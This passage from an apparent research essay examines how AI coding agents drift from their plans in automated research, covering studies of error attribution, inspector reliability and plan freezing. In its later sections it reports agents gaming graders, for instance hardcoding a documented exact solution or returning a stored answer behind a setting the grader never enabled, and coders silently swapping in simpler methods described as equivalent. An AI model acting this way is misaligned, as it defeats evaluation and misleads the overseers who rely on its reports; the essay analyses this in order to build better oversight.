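A coder can follow its plan and still produce a wrong result. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find the source of the error. They used 48 social-science papers whose results independent researchers had already reproduced. A model extracted a description of each paper's methods. Agents then wrote new analysis code from that description and the original data, without seeing the paper, its results or its code.

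The best combination, GPT-5.4 with a coding tool called OpenCode, got the sign of a coefficient right 91% of the time. More than 80% of its coefficients differed from the originals by at most 1.96 of the original standard errors. When results differed noticeably, another GPT-5.4 agent looked for the first point where the documents disagreed.

| Where the problem appears | Likely source |
|---|---|
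| The original code does something the paper omits or contradicts | The paper |
| The extracted description omits or changes something in the paper | The extraction |
| The new code doesn't follow the extracted description | The coder |
| The supplied files lack data that the analysis needs | Missing data |

Only the coder's errors are deviations from the plan it received. If the extraction leaves out a rule for excluding participants, the new code can follow its plan perfectly and still produce the wrong numbers.

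The papers accounted for the largest share of differences and the coders for the second largest, though the coders' share was much smaller for the strongest agents. In one case, the paper didn't state which number in the data stood for Democrats. Claude Code assumed 100, while OpenCode with GPT-5.4 correctly assumed 200. The number of errors blamed on papers therefore depends partly on how well the coder guesses.

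Even the same agent made different choices when it started again. Between runs, 25% to 32% of the matched coefficients differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors. One run that follows a plan successfully therefore doesn't show that the plan is precise.

The GPT-5.4 judge was better at finding differences than at identifying their source. In a human audit, reviewers confirmed 49 of 53 reported differences as meaningful. Of the 49 source labels they checked, they confirmed only 33, rejected six and were unsure about ten. Replacing GPT-5.4 with Claude also changed the share of errors attributed to the coder. Kohler and colleagues therefore treat the shares as rough indications. A pipeline that automatically rewrote the plan or the code based on these labels would often change the wrong one.

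A new research project has no original code to use as a reference, but it can keep the user's request and every version of the plan and code, then compare each version with what it came from.

### Declining quality and departure from the plan

Over many revisions, code can become longer, harder to maintain or less secure while still doing everything its plan requires. It can also become more efficient while departing from the plan, as when Claude Code replaced the slow tree search with a script that implemented another method.

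*Does Fixing Break Security?* counted broken security checks, which are evidence of declining quality. They are also deviations from the plan, but only if the plan required those protections. Quality and conformance to the plan can move in opposite directions, so a team needs to track them separately. It could run the same quality and security checks on every saved version and have an inspector compare each version with the original plan.

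### How a missed deviation becomes the baseline

Research systems usually build each version on an earlier one. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) describes a system that tries to improve on a published method, starting from that method's paper and code. In the first stage, a coding agent implements a new idea. The system marks the code as free of bugs if running it produces a results file.

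The second stage allows up to 50 trials. Each one starts from the first-stage code or the best-scoring version so far, and the stage ends when a version beats the published method. The coding agent then writes a description of the new method it has built, and the next stage tests what each part of that method contributes.

If the first version omits part of the idea but produces results, all later versions will build on it, and an inspector that reads only the latest changes will never see the omission. The coding agent may also leave the missing part out of its description. An inspector that uses this description as the plan will find that the code matches it.

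Selecting versions by score can increase the share that depart from the plan. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 versions, 50 contain a shortcut that always beats the baseline. Of the 950 that follow the plan, 5%, or about 48, also beat it. Keeping only the winning versions therefore raises the share with the shortcut from 5% to just over half.

AutoResearchEval includes real shortcuts of this kind. In one task, an agent had to learn the solutions of differential equations from training data. For one equation, the task's documentation gave the exact solution, so the agent submitted that formula without reading the data and got almost no error. In another task, on correcting errors in quantum computers, the program was supposed to search for the best configuration. It contained a working search, but returned a stored answer unless someone turned on a setting that the grader never used. An inspector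 that read the search function without checking whether it ran could easily have approved the code.

Checking code against a fixed reference version only partly protects it from drifting from the plan. Pro2 Agent requires every tuned program to be compared with the same root version, which stops small changes from adding up unnoticed, but a deviation already in the root will look normal in every comparison.

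An accepted shortcut might also spread if other agents on the team can see the code and copy it. One mistake by the inspector could then lead to more than one bad piece of code. The loop formulas given earlier leave out this effect because they assume that a false acceptance doesn't change the quality of later drafts.

Rejecting a shortcut might not stop this, because other agents can still learn from the rejected attempt how to take the shortcut. A team could test whether hiding rejected attempts works better than only marking them as failures.

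### What a frozen plan can and cannot prevent

Freezing the plan stops anyone from rewriting it to match the code. If the inspector also rereads the whole project against that plan, it gets another chance to find deviations it missed before. In the earlier accumulation model, rereading greatly improved the chance of a clean project, provided the inspector's misses were independent.

The timing of the check also matters. In the tree-search project, the evaluation agent found the change only after the experiment had used the time and computation. Comparing the rewritten training script with the original plan before the run would have given the coder a chance to restore the missing method.

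Rereading won't help with deviations that the inspector never recognises. The best models in Baumgärtner and Gurevych's study missed more than half of the real mismatches, and Abenhaïm's 15th inspection pass still led to ten corrections.

Freezing a plan also preserves its mistakes, so an inspector can enforce the plan correctly and still leave the research wrong. Strict enforcement would have kept the fixed training data in the vision-language project, even though the baseline needed new data. It also wouldn't have helped the social-science agents determine which number stood for Democrats.

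Sometimes the coder can't carry out the plan within its time and compute limits. If it can only conform or fail, it may substitute something simpler and describe that as equivalent. It therefore needs a way to report that the plan is unworkable and ask for a change. Someone other than the coder should approve the new version, record the reason for the change and keep the old version. The inspector then has to check the whole project against the revised plan, because code that conformed to the old version may not conform to the new one.
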